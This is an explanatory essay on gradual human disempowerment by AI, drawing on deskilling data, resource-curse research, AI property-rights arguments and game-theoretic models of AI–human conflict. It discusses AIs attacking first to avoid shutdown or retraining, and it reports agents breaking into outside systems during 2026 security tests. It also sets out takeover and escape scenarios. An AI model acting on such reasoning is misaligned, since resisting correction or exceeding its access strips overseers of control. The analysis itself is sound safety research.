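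Knowledge creates less dependence than goods do. If machines taught the valley's residents to make an antibiotic with their own equipment, people there could keep making it after the machines left. If drones instead delivered a drug every week that nobody in the valley could make, residents would lose their supply when the deliveries stopped. People could therefore benefit from machines and stay independent, but only to the extent that they could use the knowledge in their own workshops.

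### Skills that fade

A closed workshop can reopen as long as someone still knows the trade. One study measured how a skill changed among doctors after they started using AI for part of the work.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers introduced AI tools for detecting adenomas at the end of 2021. From then on, they decided at random which examinations would use AI, according to The Hospitalist. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared only the examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change.

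The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4 percent afterward (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after AI was introduced, even with patients' age and sex taken into account.

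Something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation, a different mix of patients and other trends over time. It found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The drop was larger at centers that had found more adenomas to begin with. This surprised the researchers, who had expected skilled doctors to be less affected, but chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because a center that does unusually well for three months often does worse in the next three.

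Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able, and a few months without AI might restore their old habits. A society would find it much harder to recover a skill that nobody had learned. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that people and firms will stop investing in a skill before machines can replace it. Suppose a student needs ten years to become a surgeon and expects machines to take over surgery in twelve. She would train for ten years to earn a surgeon's pay for two, so she chooses another career. If enough students do the same, hospitals run short of surgeons and have to buy the machines sooner.

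### What a fallback would take

People could protect themselves by keeping the ability to do without machines. In the simplest case, they need a reserve that lasts until they can produce for themselves again:

reserve = yearly need × years needed to restart production.

The valley's 31 inhabitants eat 248 sacks of wheat a year. If they could bring in a harvest within a year, they would need 248 sacks in storage, along with seed, tools and people who knew how to farm. If they first had to clear abandoned fields and build plows, and this took three years, they would need 744 sacks.

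Medicine is harder to stockpile because many drugs spoil. If a drug keeps for two years and a factory takes five years to rebuild, no stockpile can cover the gap, so people would have to keep a factory running. Electricity is harder still, because storing enough for a winter would be extremely expensive. People would need their own generators, fuel, power lines and spare transformers, and engineers who could restart the grid without the machines' help.

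These needs also depend on each other. Tractors need fuel, vaccines need refrigerators and water pumps need power, so a plan that covers each shortage separately may fail if they all happen at once. The equipment would have to work without machine-made parts or software that nobody in the valley could replace.

The people who run the fallback need regular practice, so human producers would have to supply part of what everyone uses even when there is no emergency. Suppose a machine-made dose of a drug costs $1 and a human-made dose costs $20. If human producers supply 5 percent of all doses, the average price is $1.95. People whom machines had made rich might be able to afford that, but in an emergency the human producers would still have to expand output twentyfold.

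Each buyer has a reason not to pay for a backup run by people. Suppose a clinic staffed by people costs $500,000 a year, which 1,000 households could split at $500 each. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that machine medicine stops, which without the clinic would harm each household as much as losing $100,000. That is an expected loss of $2,000 per household each year, so everyone gains if everyone pays. But a household that buys only machine medicine saves $500 and can still go to the clinic in an emergency if the others keep it open.

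A government could solve this with a tax. Switzerland, for example, does something similar by requiring importers to hold emergency stocks of food, fuel and medicines. But such stocks last for months, and rebuilding after the loss of a machine economy could take years. Politicians would also be tempted to save the money. If the risk of an interruption were 2 percent a year, a government that closed the clinic would have a 92 percent chance of getting through a four-year term without one (0.98⁴). Over fifty years, the chance of at least one interruption would be 64 percent.

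### How institutions could stop needing people

People could also lose political power while still receiving all the essential goods they need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. Its definition also requires that they have no realistic way to regain that influence. Dependence doesn't always lead to this, since farmers don't rule the city dwellers who depend on them for food.

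Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, but also because institutions can't function without people's work, taxes and cooperation. We rarely notice how much this dependence protects us, because no institution has ever been able to do without people. If AI takes over the work, people could lose their influence even if no AI tries to seize power or makes a sudden leap in ability.

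People now influence the economy as both workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output and that workers receive about 60 percent of that output. If machines do the work, wages shrink and most people have less to spend. Companies also start to let AI choose their investments and suppliers, because those that wait for human approval fall behind. At first people might still grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs. That could happen if human customers became so unimportant that companies stopped maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, including the cold storage that keeps food and medicines from spoiling.

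Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government collects $50 billion a year, of which $40 billion comes from taxes on workers. If half the workers strike for a month, it loses about $1.7 billion, or 3.3 percent of its revenue. Now suppose machines raise its revenue to $500 billion, of which only $5 billion comes from workers. The same strike costs it $0.2 billion, or 0.04 percent. Human soldiers may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbors, so protests would also be less effective if machines made up the police and the army. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to write and explain laws.

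David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that democracy came from competition between countries rather than from moral progress. If countries gave their citizens schooling and rights because educated citizens made the countries stronger, they may stop once machines add more to their strength than citizens do.

Culture has depended on people in a more basic way. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas as competing to spread, and until now every idea has needed human hosts. An ideology that told its followers to stop eating would soon disappear because its followers would die. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas by themselves, an ideology could survive even if it destroyed the people who believed it.

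A small example of an idea spreading through machines is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of text could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. They don't consider the harm large.

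Kulveit and colleagues argue that a bad economy can influence the government we might expect to correct it, and that a bad government can influence the voters who might otherwise correct it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. If the government supports people who have lost their wages, it gains power over them, which is why Imas worries about government checks.

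The process might begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams produce more, they could drive out people who work without AI, even if their output reflects human values less well.

*Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, a talk its author calls speculative, makes a milder version of the argument. It predicts that people, including friends and neighbors, will need each other less if tools serve them too well. If the nurse's patients preferred a machine's company and advice, the human economy could shrink even if machines took nothing from it.

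### The comparison with oil states

Some governments live on oil revenue and already have little need of their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the hold governments and companies have on power. A government that lives on oil has less reason to build schools, because better-educated citizens don't bring more oil out of the ground.

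This draws on a large body of research on the "resource curse". Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, summarize the standard findings that states with more oil are more likely to have autocratic governments, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals. About 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

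Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. AI won't run out, so governments would have less reason to prepare for a future without it. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and AI could replace those people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's revenue.

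But resource income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two countries that each received about $8,000 per person in resource income and were each ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine expect machines to be able to detect a revolt before it starts, which would give autocrats less reason to share.

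Norway is a more encouraging example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian, and Norwegians are among the richest and happiest people in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to excellent government. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials and a critical press. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

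Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall well, so democracies that are strong when AI arrives may keep serving their citizens. But the Norwegian government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and still needs people who work and pay taxes. Its example doesn't show whether a democracy would last if it needed nobody's work.

The comparison has other critics. Frankel (2026) argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* that experience in Norway, Chile and Australia doesn't support the belief that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing. His argument concerns the curse's economic effects, not its effect on government. One LessWrong reader of *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard explanation of the resource curse altogether. Another thought that an AI able to automate the whole economy would escape human control before unemployment became the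 main problem.

AI may also earn its owners less than oil does. An oil field can bring in money for decades, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition made AI cheap, most of the gains would go to its users, and a government might not have huge AI profits to live on. Drago and Laine hope to encourage a similar outcome. They want developers to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and eventually to give everyone their own AI to act for them. They also want stronger democratic institutions, and better protection against AI disasters so that governments have less reason to centralize control.

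### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still own the machines and receive the income. If AIs earned wages, competition among copies would push them down, or governments could tax them at more than 50 percent. The author therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small number of people rather than pass to machines.

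The author also finds it hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose power if their AIs were aligned with their wishes. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who would be few enough to agree on a response. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

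A commenter, apparently Kulveit, replies that people can own something in name only. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say over it. A state's AIs might similarly serve the state as an institution rather than any person in it. Another commenter objects that the kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual change that nobody noticed. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this.

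The two sides also disagree about culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people with money will pay for books, films and advice that do them good, and that others will imitate those who flourish. The other side replies that culture shapes what people want to buy, and that anonymous social-media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence billionaires.

It makes little difference to the nurse whether all humans lose power or a few hundred keep it, because she can't shape the laws she lives under in either case. So even if this criticism is right about humanity as a whole, most people could still be left without self-government.

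The argument that a slow change gives people time to act helps her more. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a form of universal basic capital, in which people would have to invest what the government gave them and could spend only the returns. They would still need the government to protect their property.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, with society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would respond to what they expect AI to do, much as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank, so the greatest upheaval might come before the most powerful machines are built.

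Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect companies and countries that hold back to lose out to those that don't. Workers can do far more damage by striking before machines take over their jobs than afterward. If Jedlička is right that people will act on their expectations, they may organize while their labor is still needed.

### Communities that live apart

The Amish, a Christian group who limit their use of modern technology, live beside a much richer and stronger society. They number about 400,000, nearly all in the United States, where they make up roughly one person in 850. Their churches decide which inventions to accept. Many Amish households refuse electricity from the public grid but use diesel engines or bottled gas.

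The Amish are only partly separate from other Americans. They sell them milk, vegetables, furniture and building work, and buy fuel, cloth, tools and land. Farmland around the largest settlements has become so expensive that most families there no longer live mainly by farming, which makes them more dependent on outside customers. The Amish also use hospitals, although they usually pay the bills through their own communities. Because their children generally leave school after eighth grade, they train almost no doctors, and they couldn't replace the hospitals if other Americans stopped running them.

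The surrounding state also protects the land of the Amish, maintains their roads and defends them with an army in which they don't serve. They pay income and property taxes, but a 1965 law lets self-employed Amish stay out of Social Security, the public pension system, because they look after their own elderly. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. A committee of outsiders had organized their defense, since the Amish generally avoid going to court. But in *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay Social Security taxes for his workers, and Congress didn't change the law for employers like him until 1988.

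The Amish show that a community can refuse technologies for generations while its neighbors adopt them. But they trade with those neighbors, can vote, and belong to the same species and religious tradition as the legislators and judges who made exceptions for them. People living beside machines might have none of these advantages.

North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, comes much closer to full separation. It covers about 60 square kilometers and belongs to India. Most estimates put its population between 50 and 200, but nobody knows, because the islanders drive visitors away. They live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and sell nothing to the outside world. But they have made arrowheads with iron from shipwrecks, and Indian officials and anthropologists used to bring them coconuts. Their independence also means living without a hospital.

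The islanders can keep out fishermen and missionaries with arrows, but they could not keep out a navy. Indian law bans visits, and patrols keep boats several kilometers away, partly because the islanders probably have no immunity to common diseases. After the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary, in 2018, the police arrested the people who had helped him reach the island and left the islanders alone.

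The Great Andamanese, who lived on larger islands in the same archipelago, numbered several thousand before Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858. Disease and violence killed most of them, and only a few dozen of their descendants remain. The British wanted a harbor, and North Sentinel, which is ringed by coral reefs, doesn't have one.

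## Who would keep the boundary between unequal powers

India protects North Sentinel Island, but nobody could protect people living beside superintelligent machines, because the machines would be the strongest power. They would need their own reasons to respect the boundary. One possible reason is that they would rely on property law among themselves, and might weaken it by violating people's property rights.

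### A law that machines need too

Robin Hanson compares living among superintelligent machines to retiring in another country. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he writes that a retiree wants company she likes, low prices and protection from theft, and has little reason to care whether the locals share her values. People could similarly live off their property among far more capable machines, if the machines used the same law with people as with each other. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson adds that our descendants should hesitate to break deeply rooted contract law, because one violation could lead to others. He accepts that this might not work in every scenario.

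Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops the argument with the example of Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it all by amending the Constitution or winning a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

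The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from a simpler calculation. A machine gains from taking someone's property if the property is worth more to it than the cost of the theft plus what it would have gained from the owner's work. Suppose a farmer's field is worth $1,000 to a machine. Taking it would cost $100 and end trade worth $50, so the machine would gain $850. But if the machine also owns property worth $100,000, and the theft makes other machines one percentage point more likely to take that property, the expected loss is $1,000 and the machine leaves the field alone. If the theft raised the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be $100 and the machine would take the field.

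This protection grows as machines get richer, because they have more to lose. But it works only if a theft from people makes machines feel less safe.

Machines would probably settle disputes among themselves outside human courts, because a two-year lawsuit would feel like 2,000 years to a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person. Separate legal systems can recognize each other's property rights, as those of France and Japan do. But machine courts could stop recognizing human property rights without changing any of the rules machines use among themselves.

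Machines could also exclude people by a general rule. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan asks why machines wouldn't exclude everyone who produces nothing. Assadi answers that any machine may become obsolete when better ones arrive, and would then want to keep its savings. Filan suggests that machines could avoid obsolescence through upgrades that would be harder to perform on people. Assadi wonders why people couldn't have upgrades too.

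A rule that excluded people for being human would avoid Assadi's difficulty, because an obsolete machine would still be a machine. Assadi doubts that machines would unite on that basis. He expects organizations to include people and many kinds of AI with different skills. He also thinks denying AIs rights would make conflict between machines and people more likely, and compares such conflict to slave revolts.

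His main evidence that theft ruins economies is Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized factories, land and grain. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Machines that took land from people who only collected rent would not lose any workers.

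Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it has no other machines to fear. He thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance that AI software will improve itself explosively at only 5 to 10 percent. The argument also fails if machines can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* thinks the law would have to prevent any such concentration of power, since small elites with a military advantage have oppressed most people throughout history.

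### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein give machines a different reason to keep the peace, the profit from trading with people. They begin with an AI that has somewhat different goals from its owner and is powerful enough to resist. The law treats the AI as property, so its owner can shut it down or retrain it. The owner has good reason to, because an AI that shares 80 percent of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 percent. The AI therefore has reason to strike first, and it might have to disable the police and the army as well as the owner, since they would support the owner.

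Salib and Goldstein assign points to each outcome. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down. The points are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI is better off attacking in both cases, and so are people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

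Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI already expects people to shut it down. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off may not help either. People would have to promise to treat it well enough that it got more by obeying them than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. But they would keep this promise only if they still got more than 3,000 themselves. That is possible if controlling the AI is worth 5,000 to them, but not if it is worth 3,999, because giving up 1,000 would leave them with 2,999.

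A peace treaty between humans and AIs would be unenforceable, because no court could punish the winner of a war. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their example, each trade gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking at the start.

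### What peace has to be worth

This calculation values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued later trades less, peace would generally need more trades to become the better choice. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 points, less than a successful attack yields. Peace does better only if the decline is smaller than 0.06 percent per trade. Larger gains per trade would allow a steeper decline, so the result depends on how much machines gain from trading with people and how patient they are.

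Even when peace is better for both sides, each has to trust the other, because if both expect an attack, both still do better by attacking. If lasting peace is worth 10,000 points to an AI, peace is its better choice as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 83 percent. If peace is worth only 5,100 points, the chance has to be below 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant these rights early, while AIs are still weak, because giving up the chance to exploit them would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

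The gains from trade also depend on what machines are short of. If they lack computer chips, they might hire people to maintain their equipment, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If they lack energy, supporting people uses up energy the machines want. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

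Under full separation, peace gives each side only the 3,000 points it would get by ignoring the other. The situation is then the same as in the first game, where each side does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore supports partial separation at best. Assadi's version doesn't have this problem, because he assumes that machines need nothing from people.

Their argument also assumes that people could still inflict heavy losses in a war. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would accept a peaceful split that gave them more. Suppose instead that machines had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent. Machines could expect about 98 percent from fighting and people about 1 percent. A peaceful split would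 still be possible, but it would leave people with at most about 2 percent. If people owned 40 percent of everything, they would own about 20 times as much as they could defend.

Two percent of a vastly larger economy might still feed everyone. But if machines could defeat humans with almost no losses and gained nothing from trading with us, Salib and Goldstein think that giving the machines rights would make no difference. "We are dead either way," they write. They add that even a superintelligence might not be that powerful, because it could still have something to lose in a war or some use for human work.

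### The conquest of the Americas

Trade has sometimes helped keep the peace between groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence. The European conquest of the Americas is a harder test, because one side became much stronger than the other.

Around the Great Lakes, French and British traders relied on Native hunters for furs, and both empires wanted Native allies in their wars. This gave Native nations considerable bargaining power. They lost much of it after 1815, when Britain and the United States had stopped fighting and American settlers wanted farmland more than furs. The settlers didn't need the Native owners' help to use the land, and machines could similarly use a wheat field without the farmer's help.

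The Cherokee had more than trade to protect them. By the late 1820s, they had a written constitution, a newspaper, farms and treaties with the United States. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia gave their land to white citizens by lottery anyway. In 1838, soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokee west, and thousands died.

The theft did not make white Georgians stop trusting their own property rights. The lottery winners received legal titles, which courts enforced against other white people. The theft did not spread as Hanson and Assadi's argument requires, because everyone could see that the line ran between white people and Native Americans, and the line between machines and people would be at least as clear.

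Assadi replies that the removal wasn't obviously in the interest of the United States. It made other Native nations less willing to trust American offers and so made later wars more expensive. But the United States could afford those wars, and it kept the land.

Assadi points out that even the conquistadors left people some of their property. The city-state of Tlaxcala helped Hernán Cortés defeat the Aztecs in 1521, and in return kept its own government and special privileges under Spanish rule, though epidemics killed most of its people over the following century. Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited the conquerors, because the settlers there were much stronger and found no local authority to negotiate with.

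He concludes that people would be safest if many kinds of AI developed gradually within human society, and least safe if humans suddenly met a powerful, sharply separate society of machines. That counts against separation as a way to keep people safe, although the Cherokee show that decades of living under treaties and adopting a neighbor's institutions can fail to protect them too.

### A thousand generations in one

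Bryan Caplan thinks that a small risk of conflict adds up quickly when one side lives much faster. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that emulated people would probably do terrible things to the first generation of ordinary people they met. If an em runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, about 1,000 em generations pass during one human generation. Suppose each has a 0.1 percent chance of going to war with people, independently of the others. The chance of peace throughout is

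0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

For a 90 percent chance of peace, the risk in each em generation would have to be about 0.01 percent.

But the risks might not be independent. If each peaceful generation halved the risk for the next, the total risk would be only about 0.2 percent, no matter how many generations followed. Caplan expects the risk to rise. Within a few of their own generations, ems would see themselves as a separate people. They would greatly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and do no work.

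He makes this prediction only about AIs with humanlike minds. If AIs are psychologically more like robots, he expects people to stay in charge of politics and business. In that case, the machines' psychology would keep people safe, regardless of the law.

Thinking faster than people also makes trade with them less attractive to a machine. At one trade a day, the 1,667 trades in Salib and Goldstein's example would take about four and a half years. To a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, that would feel like more than 4,500 years, so even a little impatience could make an attack more appealing.

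### Rivals and wars among machines

A machine that wanted nothing people owned might still act against them, for example to stop them from building a rival, as Nate Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?*. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year that people would build a rival that took half of the first machine's resources, its expected loss would be 0.05 percent of its resources a year. That is half a million times the billionth of its resources that sparing Earth might take, so a machine willing to leave people their planet might still insist on supervising them.

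Paul Christiano thinks war among AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In a war, as in the race for growth discussed earlier, any machine that slowed down to spare people would be at a disadvantage. A machine might also take people's power stations to win. Even governments that normally respect property seize ships, houses and farmland in wartime.

Christiano thinks weaker AIs could be dangerous too. An AI that could only just win a takeover might threaten to kill people unless they surrendered, and then carry out the threat. It might also kill people because it had no other way to be sure they wouldn't fight back. A much stronger AI could be more patient.

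Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly become too strong to challenge. But such an AI wouldn't need property law to protect it from other machines. Assadi's argument is strongest if there are many similarly powerful machines, though that is also when people are most at risk of being caught in a war among them.

A lasting peace would probably limit what people could build. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* says the first superintelligence would have to interfere only if people tried to build new superintelligences to serve the human economy. Both sides would therefore have to agree to the separation and commit to it in advance. A reader concluded that people would have to give up any AI that could improve itself into a superintelligence, and the paper's author agreed.

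Machines would have to check that people kept this promise. They might inspect data centers, chip factories and universities, and would decide which computers were too powerful. If the nurse's hospital wanted a large computer to search for new drugs, it might need the machines' permission. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections too, but they signed a treaty that lets them withdraw, and people might not have that choice.

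Salib and Goldstein want people to impose similar limits on machines. AIs would need human oversight to improve themselves, and would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities secret. People could also prepare a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. But a machine strong enough to forbid rival AIs would have good reason to forbid that system too. Which side inspects the other would depend on which was stronger when they made the rules.

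### Control or release

People will be stronger than machines at first, so they will have to decide whether to keep machines under control or let them go. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* argues that forcing a superintelligence to stay in the human economy would cause the conflict people fear. The superintelligence would have to compete with people for the resources they need, when it could have found others elsewhere. It might follow its orders to the letter while defeating their purpose, and it would eventually escape and regard people as enemies. The paper recommends giving it legal independence and agreeing that neither side will interfere with the other.

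The objection is that people can't undo a machine's release. Before they release it, they may still be able to switch it off or change its goals. Afterward, it can buy computers, copy itself and grow until nobody can stop it. Salib and Goldstein recognize a similar danger in their own proposal. Giving machines rights might delay a war from a time when people had some chance of winning to a time when they had none.

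Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose keeping control of the machines carries a 30 percent risk of war, and people would lose 40 percent of such wars. Their chance of defeat would be 12 percent. If releasing the machines cut the risk of war to 10 percent but raised the chance of losing one to 99 percent, the chance of defeat would be 9.9 percent. But if control carried only a 20 percent risk of war, it would be safer than release, with an 8 percent chance of defeat. Release makes sense only if it cuts the risk of war by a larger factor than it raises the chance of losing one.

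The case for release also depends on machines wanting to leave. If developers could train a superintelligence to want to work for people, they would not need force to keep it in the human economy. Without that ability, they would have little reason to expect it to honor an agreement once it no longer had to.

Even today's AI systems are hard to control. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. In OpenAI's case, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An agent can therefore cross a boundary just because something useful is on the other side. People could still stop the agents and pause training, but in some cases they acted only after the damage was done.

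Few of the rules on such systems were binding by October 2026. Leading American AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court could enforce it. The European Union had a binding law on AI but had postponed its duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. New York's law on the most advanced models was due to take effect in January 2027. These laws impose duties on the companies and people who develop or use AI, so they would not bind a machine that had no owner.
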